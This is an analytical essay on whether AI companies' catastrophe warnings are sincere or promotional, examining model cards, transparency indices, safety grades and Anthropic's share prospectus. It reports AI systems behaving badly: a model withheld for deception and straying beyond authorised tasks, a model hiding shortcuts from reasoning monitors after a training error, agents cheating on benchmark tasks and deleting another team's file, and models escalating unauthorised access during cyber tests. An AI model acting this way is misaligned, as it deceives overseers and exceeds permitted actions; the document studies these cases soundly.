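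Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but still objects to his proposals. He argues that all of them benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring competitors to adopt testing that it already does, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators could stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match those salaries would come from funders with a stake in the company. Unlike these evaluators, the bank supervisors Amodei offered as a precedent have government backing.

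Amodei asked governments to require the same access at other labs, so he and Karpf are closer on enforcement than this criticism suggests. Karpf also argues that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slower industry but still didn't delay Anthropic's share offering, which is harder to answer.

### Fears older than the companies

Mathematicians worried about machines taking control long before anyone had an AI product to sell. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that it would happen, and Norbert Wiener issued a similar warning less than a decade later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Marketing departments therefore didn't invent the fear, but this history doesn't explain why a company repeats it now. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely than others both to fear it and to start a company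 to build it, so sincere belief and commercial interest will often go together.

Staff at rival companies share the concern. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the statement did not come only from employees acting on their own.

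The labs have sometimes asked for different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of innovation. A few days later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That power could stop one of Anthropic's own releases, but it would also heavily burden smaller competitors.

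Analysts outside the labs disagree about the danger. Peter Slattery of MIT told ABC News in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that he found the idea of AI escaping control credible but its likelihood very uncertain. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the media hype about existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". The summer's incidents are evidence of AI systems attacking targets that nobody had chosen, although testers had removed some safeguards.

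The warnings also contain material that a promoter would probably leave out. In a long essay in January, Amodei named AI companies themselves as a source of danger, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz nevertheless said that the same essay read partly as a "positioning statement", and counted twelve uses of its phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei begins by asserting AI's great potential without arguing for it. The September warning did open with the prediction that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so investors could have found a reason to buy shares there rather than in the passage about botnets.

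### What the warnings cost

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because an insincere speaker would find it too expensive. Suppose a lab considers delaying a risky model. The delay costs C in lost sales and brings B in commercial benefits, such as good publicity and fewer lawsuits. A lab that cares only about money delays if B is greater than C. A lab that also puts a value V on preventing harm delays if B + V is greater than C. The delay therefore separates the two only when

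B < C < B + V

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to delay a product, and only one is worried about its risks. A delay would cost either lab $200 million in lost sales and bring $150 million in commercial benefits. The worried lab also values the extra safety at $100 million, so only that lab delays. If the commercial benefits rise to $250 million, both delay. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the lost sales, but they rarely know how much a company gained, so an expensive delay may be weaker evidence of concern than it seems.

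OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI gave up the return on an expensive model while racing Anthropic, and the reason made the model sound unreliable as well as powerful.

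OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them, and another incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have driven customers away. The gap in its product line was also short, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay is still the strongest evidence OpenAI has given that its warnings are more than promotion, because a company using danger only as a sales pitch would have preferred to describe the risk and release the model anyway.

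Altman said on September 11 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). An offering could have valued the company at $1 trillion. But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, after SpaceX went public and its shares rose and then tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September, and Altman said the company felt no pressure to hurry. A company worried only about its share price could have made the same decision, so the delay is weak evidence of concern about safety. Anthropic, whose leader had issued the more detailed warning, published its prospectus the following month.

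Anthropic has faced political retaliation from the Trump administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. A more serious conflict followed in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors.

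Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Judge Rita Lin suspended them in March and described them as illegal retaliation, though an appeals court declined in April to suspend a related order. The revenue figure was a litigant's forecast, and the dispute also won Claude many new users, but the threatened loss was far larger than any likely gain from publicity. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large commercial risk for a principle. It is less direct evidence about the catastrophe warnings, because the Pentagon was objecting to limits on how it could use Claude.

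Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he didn't estimate what those choices cost. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. The delay now looks very expensive, but nobody knew then how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have expected it to cost much less.

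Most of the other gestures required little sacrifice. An essay demands almost nothing of its author, and embedded evaluators are little burden to a large company unless they find something embarrassing and can publish it. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models could turn out to be expensive, but it began too recently for anyone to add up the lost sales.

### Whether distant dangers hide present harms

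Kayser-Bril's charge that warnings about future risks draw attention away from present harms can be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. A legislature that spends a year debating superintelligence has less time to address biased hiring software.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In their experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern. The experiments didn't measure how politicians divide their limited time and legislation between catastrophic risks and immediate harms.

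In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results that met their criteria. The documents, collected until July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research documents. De and Lima developed a set of codes on samples of the documents, and De then applied it to all 75. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language creates authority and what it leaves out.

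De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but seldom said who would face consequences when somebody got hurt. The companies welcomed regulation as long as it was light, or in Anthropic's word "surgical". They compared AI with nuclear power and aircraft, which made it sound both dangerous and manageable by experts. OpenAI went further in its charter, writing that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society. It thus used a warning about the technology as a reason to build more of it.

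These documents discussed present harms such as bias, misinformation and people trusting AI too much, alongside biological weapons and deceptive systems. The study didn't report how much space each subject received, so it can't show that one displaced the other. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, that three companies can't represent the industry, and that they didn't measure how readers responded. Because they excluded marketing pages, the study can't show whether danger appears in sales material. The study is better evidence that companies use safety to claim authority than that they use catastrophe to sell products.

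### What sincerity and promotion each predict

Both explanations can be true of the same company, or even the same sentence, but they lead to different expectations about what companies will do.

| | If the warning is sincere | If it is promotion | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the fear began** | Before there was a product | With the product or the search for investors | Long before: Turing in 1951, and Amodei's own work by 2016 |
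| **Timing of warnings** | When new evidence appears | Near launches and share offerings | Both: the September warnings followed the Hugging Face attack, and those in June coincided with launches and filings |
| **Kinds of danger** | Includes dangers that embarrass the company | Mostly dangers that imply great power | Mostly the powerful kind, with exceptions such as Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan |
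| **What insiders say on leaving** | The same as before, or something more alarming | That the company exaggerated | Coxon was more alarming, and gave up shares to leave |
| **Outside tests** | Confirm the capability | Find much less than the company claimed | Largely confirmed for Mythos; little sign of the feared misuse when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 |
| **Rules the company requests** | Bind the company even when that hurts it | Mainly burden its competitors | Mixed: a government power to block models could hurt Anthropic, but Karpf argues that its later proposals all benefit it |
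| **Costly action** | Accepts losses larger than the commercial gain | Stops at essays and cheap gestures | Anthropic risked billions in its dispute with the Pentagon; OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly in its own interest; the delayed share offering cost little |

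## What model cards and system cards report and leave out

Buyers who want firmer information than a slogan or an essay can read the model card or system card. Researchers often treat these documents as evidence, but the company writes them itself, often while launching the product.

### What the model card was for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a short document, called a model card, to every trained model. The card would explain what the model was for, what data was used to train and test it, and where it worked badly. It would also report results separately for different groups and conditions, because an average can hide a serious failure. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates for men and women, for young and old people, and for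 combinations such as older women.

A smile detector does one thing, so its developers can list most of the conditions that matter. People use a general-purpose model for tasks as varied as writing code, summarising medical notes and answering customers, and no document could give an error rate for every use. Its developer has to pick a few tests out of thousands, and so has far more influence over the impression the card leaves.

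### A system card from October 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long, and its chapter on severe dangers takes up most of them, from page 13 to at least page 92. Before that chapter, a summary is followed by five pages on Google's protections, such as safety training, safeguards that operate while people use the model, and action against accounts that misuse it. The chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and the chance that humans lose control of the system. In the part on weapons, Google describes how an attacker might use the model, compares the model's abilities with a danger level, reports on outside testing and draws a conclusion. The chapter gives businesses little information about ordinary errors, such as how often Argon misreads a refund policy.

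Google chose to test for dangers in the areas where early research suggests that severe harm is most likely, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that most of the report covers risks few customers will ever encounter.

Some gaps in model cards are unintentional. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from people who monitor it. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

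Testers also decide how hard to try to draw out a model's full abilities. A model may fail at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor instructions, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Google's report has sections on drawing out the model's full abilities and on deliberate underperformance. Without such detail, readers can't tell which explanation for a low score is right.

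The version of a model that a company tests may differ from the one a customer uses. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) said that Google may update its cards as it improves or revises a model. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) concluded that Grok 4 "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control", but this conclusion depended partly on a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A business that builds its own product on Grok may write its own system prompt, in which case xAI's conclusion may not apply.

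Companies also set the level at which a result counts as alarming. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model gives amateurs "substantial" help in planning an attack, and in a trial the model raises their success rate from 10% to 18%. The company could accurately call this either a modest improvement or a near doubling. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to replace such wording with thresholds outsiders can measure.

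Finally, a company chooses when to publish safety information. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 and promoted it for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google published its main post about Argon's safety on October 13, the same day Kavukcuoglu announced the general release. Prospective customers could therefore read about the model's strengths 13 days before that post appeared, though most couldn't use the model yet.

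### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies publish about their main models. It uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover how a model is made, including its data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven sent in their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others they considered too important to leave out. Two people scored each item separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

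The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

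Much of the fall in the average comes from changes to the indicators and to the group of companies scored. The 2025 Index kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55, and rewrote, split or merged the other 36. Some became harder to satisfy. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. The four companies new to the Index averaged less than 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from about 55 to 49.

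Facts that companies have stopped publishing are better evidence of a retreat. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%.

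The results also show that 12 of the 13 companies reported tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three reported how well their safeguards worked. None reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

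A company can score high on the Index by publishing a lot, even if its product is poor. For example, IBM reported a mark of 0.81 for protecting personal information, on a scale where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point on the Index for reporting 0.2.

### Whether business customers learn more

The four companies in the Transparency Index that sell their models mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. Seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that the researchers class as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 23. The researchers suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This fits the theory of unraveling, since a purchasing department is more likely than a casual user to notice what a seller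 leaves out.

Part of the gap may exist because all four business sellers wrote their own reports, in which they could reveal facts the researchers would never have found. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest. But the other three that did so (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged only 36, so self-reporting can't explain the whole gap.

The choice of companies probably also affected the results. The researchers scored Anthropic, xAI and four others even though they submitted no report, but companies that sell to businesses and declined to take part, such as Cohere, dropped out of the sample. One company declined, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. The Index may therefore have included mainly those business-focused companies that were proud of their openness.

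IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs weren't leading the race to build the most capable model, so details of their methods, including data and computing power, were also worth less to a rival. The business sellers' advantage was largest on these subjects, where they earned about five times as many points as the other companies. Amazon, which has far more money than these three to spend on training models, scored 39, close to Google's 41.

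*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a study of finished products, however, gives little reason to think that selling to businesses makes a company more open about safety. It looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 63% of the safety information was missing for agents that automate business tasks, compared with 43% for chat agents. For agents that browse the web, 64% was missing. Business sellers may tell customers more in private, under confidentiality agreements.

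### Agents without cards of their own

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and none from outside tests for 23. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 facts they sought, about 15%, and the gaps clustered in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other software.

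Leon Staufer, who led the work, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and what its developer allows it to do. Suppose a supplier's model card reports that the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document in one case out of 200. That may be tolerable in a program that summarises documents. If the hypothetical startup uses the same model in an agent that can issue refunds, an attacker who sends 200 messages can expect one refund. The supplier can't test for this because it doesn't know what the startup has allowed the agent to do.

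Developers had documented this kind of attack for only two of the 30 agents. The Agent Index counts only what developers publish, so some developers may have run careful tests without publishing the results.

### Grades for safety practices

The AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do as well as what they publish. The summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to June 3. The Future of Life Institute also sent each company a questionnaire. Each of the seven reviewers chose how to weight the indicators and graded the companies from A to F in each area. The institute then averaged the grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The three companies that failed were xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. In information sharing, Anthropic received a B+ and Mistral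 a D-.

These grades depend more on judgement than the Transparency Index's points do, and some indicators reward agreement with the institute. A company gets credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against the race to superintelligence. The four companies that did not return the questionnaire ranked lowest. They may be less careful than the others, but the reviewers also had less information about them.

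Mistral's low marks reflect more than a disagreement about extinction. It also failed the area on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks and user privacy, and it scored only 18 points on the Transparency Index, which mostly covers ordinary matters such as data and terms of use. Mistral could still reasonably object to the emphasis on catastrophe. One of the six areas is existential safety, and the institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the dangers of advanced AI. A company that considers those dangers remote would see little point in publishing a plan for them.

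### Research on products in use

Companies also report failures in research papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for problems that matter once a product is in use, such as hallucinations, misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons to avoid research that could slow sales or attract regulators, and that they have concentrated their safety work on models before release.

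The universities' share was only 6%, so a company's own commercial interests can't explain most of the shortage. Strauss and colleagues reply that academics lack the necessary data because companies keep the records of how people use their products and how those products fail. Commercial pressure may therefore hold back research at universities too.

The results also varied by subject. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues credited the companies with 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, out of about 1,500, twice the universities' rate. On medicine and misinformation, the companies published at less than half the universities' rate. Companies may study hallucinations more because they can fix them and sell the improvement, whereas research on misinformation mostly benefits people who aren't their customers. A desire to avoid embarrassing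 subjects wouldn't by itself explain the work on hallucinations.

These counts are approximate because a search for words such as "hallucinations" and "clinician" misses papers that use other terms. Strauss and colleagues also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, where both companies report some of their tests for everyday failures.

### Late and missing reports

A model card published after release can't help early users choose a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, a product director for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Stanford HAI called the documents "significantly delayed" and noted that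 British lawmakers had questioned the delay, given Google's public commitments to release them.

Google's explanation has some merit, because an early release can reveal flaws and the model may change before the final version. But a free user faces the same errors whether or not the model is called experimental, and Google decides how long to keep the label.

Companies also decide what counts as a new model. In February 2026, critics complained that Google had upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing a new safety report. Deep Think lets a Gemini model use much more computing time on a hard problem, so Google could regard it as a setting of a model it had already documented. But extra computing time can make a model better at dangerous tasks, and Google had published a separate card for the Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think in August 2025.

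Other companies have been late too. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated August 20, 2025, six weeks after the launch. Customers can't tell from such a delay whether the results were bad or the paperwork was unfinished. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure about the risks of the most capable models, which may leave companies less room to delay.

### The training error that Google disclosed

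Google was more candid in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to rig a test instead of solving the problem. If developers penalise a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

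Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any product, according to a passage of the Argon safety report that Cheng quoted. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, from 100 to 126, the number that a person reading the reasoning would miss rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

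Google had reasons not to disclose this episode, since doing so meant admitting a mistake and giving critics precise figures showing that a common way of monitoring AI can fail. A company that wanted only to promote Argon would probably have left it out.

However, few customers choose a model on such grounds, and the result supported Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The figures don't show how often Argon itself hides its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa reported that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but a customer can't compare "rare" in one company's report with "rare" in another's unless somebody gives both models the same test.

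### The same test for every company

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to make such comparisons possible. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan promises to publish every result, so a developer can't withdraw a bad score as vendors could in the Vals AI study of legal tools. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

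The tracker's results for eight of the 20 models appear below. Those for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
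| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8% to nearly 63%, so a careful report on one of a company's models is a poor guide to another. The results don't contradict what Google reported about Argon, which is a different model and was tested differently.

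Small differences in the table may mean little because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could explain the gap between Astra and Fable, but the gap between either of them and Grok is too large for that.

Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). A company could still advertise the same result as 98.6% resistance.

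Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because a security company may gain customers when people worry about AI agents. That interest doesn't obviously favour one developer over another, whereas a developer that writes its own card always has an interest in making its own model look good.

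The tracker also measures some everyday failures. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 31% for dark patterns (designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make). A shop owner could use these figures to compare suppliers before letting an agent deal with customers, but would still need a separate test to find out how often the agent gets a refund wrong.

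## What investors and regulators must be told

A company can usually leave an embarrassing result out of a system card without breaking any law. If it leaves the same result out of the document it uses to sell shares to the public, investors who lose money can sue. Lawyers therefore fill these documents with warnings about what could harm investors, called risk factors. A company that plays down its product's errors in an advertisement may describe them at length in a securities filing.

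### Why an omission costs more than a warning

An American company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors receive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled.

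Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or usually even that they read the document. The company's main defence is to show that something else caused the fall in the share price. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated carefully, so each of them has a reason to ask for more warnings.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size, so an unlikely disaster can be material if it would ruin the company.

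Suppose the hypothetical startup goes public and raises $500 million. A data leak later cuts its share price by 40%, and the buyers lose $200 million. A paragraph warning of leaks would have cost $5,000 in legal fees and deterred hardly any investors. The startup should include it if there is more than a 1 in 40,000 chance that a leak happens and a court holds the company liable for the omission. On its website, the startup has the opposite incentive, because the same paragraph could lose customers and leaving it out usually costs nothing.

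Companies face the most pressure to disclose risks when they offer shares to the public. Once the shares are trading, investors mostly sue under a different provision, Rule 10b-5, and must show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates that rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

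A warning also protects a company less if it describes a past event as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders might misuse people's data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without deciding the question.

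### Vague promises to investors

Courts treat puffery in securities cases much as they do in advertising. If a statement is too vague to influence a reasonable investor, it isn't material, and investors can't recover money over it. Goldman Sachs told shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first," and shareholders sued, alleging that it was betting against some of those clients at the time. After more than a decade of litigation, an appeals court ended their class action in 2023 because the statements were much more general than the misconduct that later came to light.

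Courts don't always excuse promises about safety as puffery. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, investors sued over the company's assurances about safety, which Massey called puffery. A federal judge rejected that defence in 2012. Massey had discussed safety repeatedly and published accident rates that the investors said were false. The case settled for $265 million.

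A frontier lab that writes "we take safety seriously" is probably as well protected from shareholder lawsuits as Goldman Sachs was when it made similarly general statements about its business. But a court can check a specific claim, such as "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release." A lab that offers safety as a reason to buy its product will also find it harder to argue later that safety didn't matter to investors.

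### How a long list can inform less

The Supreme Court warned in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a very low standard of materiality might lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

Warnings are also less informative when companies add them just to be safe. Suppose one company in ten has a serious problem with leaks. If only those companies warn about leaks, an investor can infer from a warning that the company has the problem. If nine in ten of the other companies add the same warning, a company that warns has an 11% chance of having the problem (0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9]), compared with the 10% an investor would have guessed without reading anything.

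The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common subject was reputation, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Companies did start using much more AI in those two years, but they also copy one another's warnings, because leaving out one that most competitors include looks negligent.

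More warnings in these filings don't necessarily mean more facts. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies leave out nearly all their harmful AI incidents. A company can warn every year that its AI "may produce inaccurate results" without disclosing any case in which it did.

Investors learn more from specific risk disclosures than from general ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices react more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors name particular places, people and amounts. Changes in wording are informative too. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that altered their reports, especially the risk factors, tended to have poor returns in the following months. Investors had evidently missed the changes when the reports came out.

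In 2020 the SEC tried to make companies' lists of risk factors more readable. A company whose list runs to more than 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages and put risks that could apply to any business at the end.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Risk factors take up about 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, when such sections were generally shorter. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common.

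Anthropic gives investors a less common warning, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. Semafor's business columnists had already written a mock version of such a passage in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?* It began with a statement that the company could not guarantee its products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

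Anthropic's lawyers worded the company's warning about human extinction carefully. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). The sentence reports only that people have raised concerns, which is certainly true. It gives no probability, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Including a probability would have given investors more information, but it would also have given plaintiffs more to attack. The warning could help Anthropic defend itself against lawsuits after an accident short of extinction.

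Other passages contain facts that an investor could use. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By writing "have been", Anthropic admitted that the risk had already materialised, which matters after the Facebook case.

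Anthropic also openly discloses that it depends on its own models, which write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. In the filing, quoted by Nolan, it warns that if the models misbehave, they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result". The company adds that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

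Some warnings concern how safety affects sales. Anthropic states that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprise customers, that safety incidents could therefore hurt it disproportionately, and that its caution could slow it down. These statements describe the commercial case for and against a reputation for safety fairly completely. But they include no figures, so readers can't tell how many customers chose Claude because of this positioning, or how much revenue a delay costs.

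Anthropic also warns that it needs the best models to succeed and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, which is close to what its critics say about the whole industry.

Anthropic gives less attention to at least one everyday failure, people's overreliance on AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that the company mentions overreliance only once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. Ordinary failures may still matter a great deal to shareholders. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats misbehaving models mainly as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems. Shareholders would lose money through lawsuits, security costs, slower releases and reduced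 trust among business customers.

### Whether the warnings bind anyone

According to a commentary by The State of AI, Anthropic could once discuss extinction with little downside because the subject set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, a statement about extinction becomes a legal representation of what managers think could go wrong. But the law punishes companies far more for understating risks than for overstating them, so a prospectus warning is weak evidence that managers are afraid. The disclosure about the four models is more telling because it describes particular events that could put off customers.

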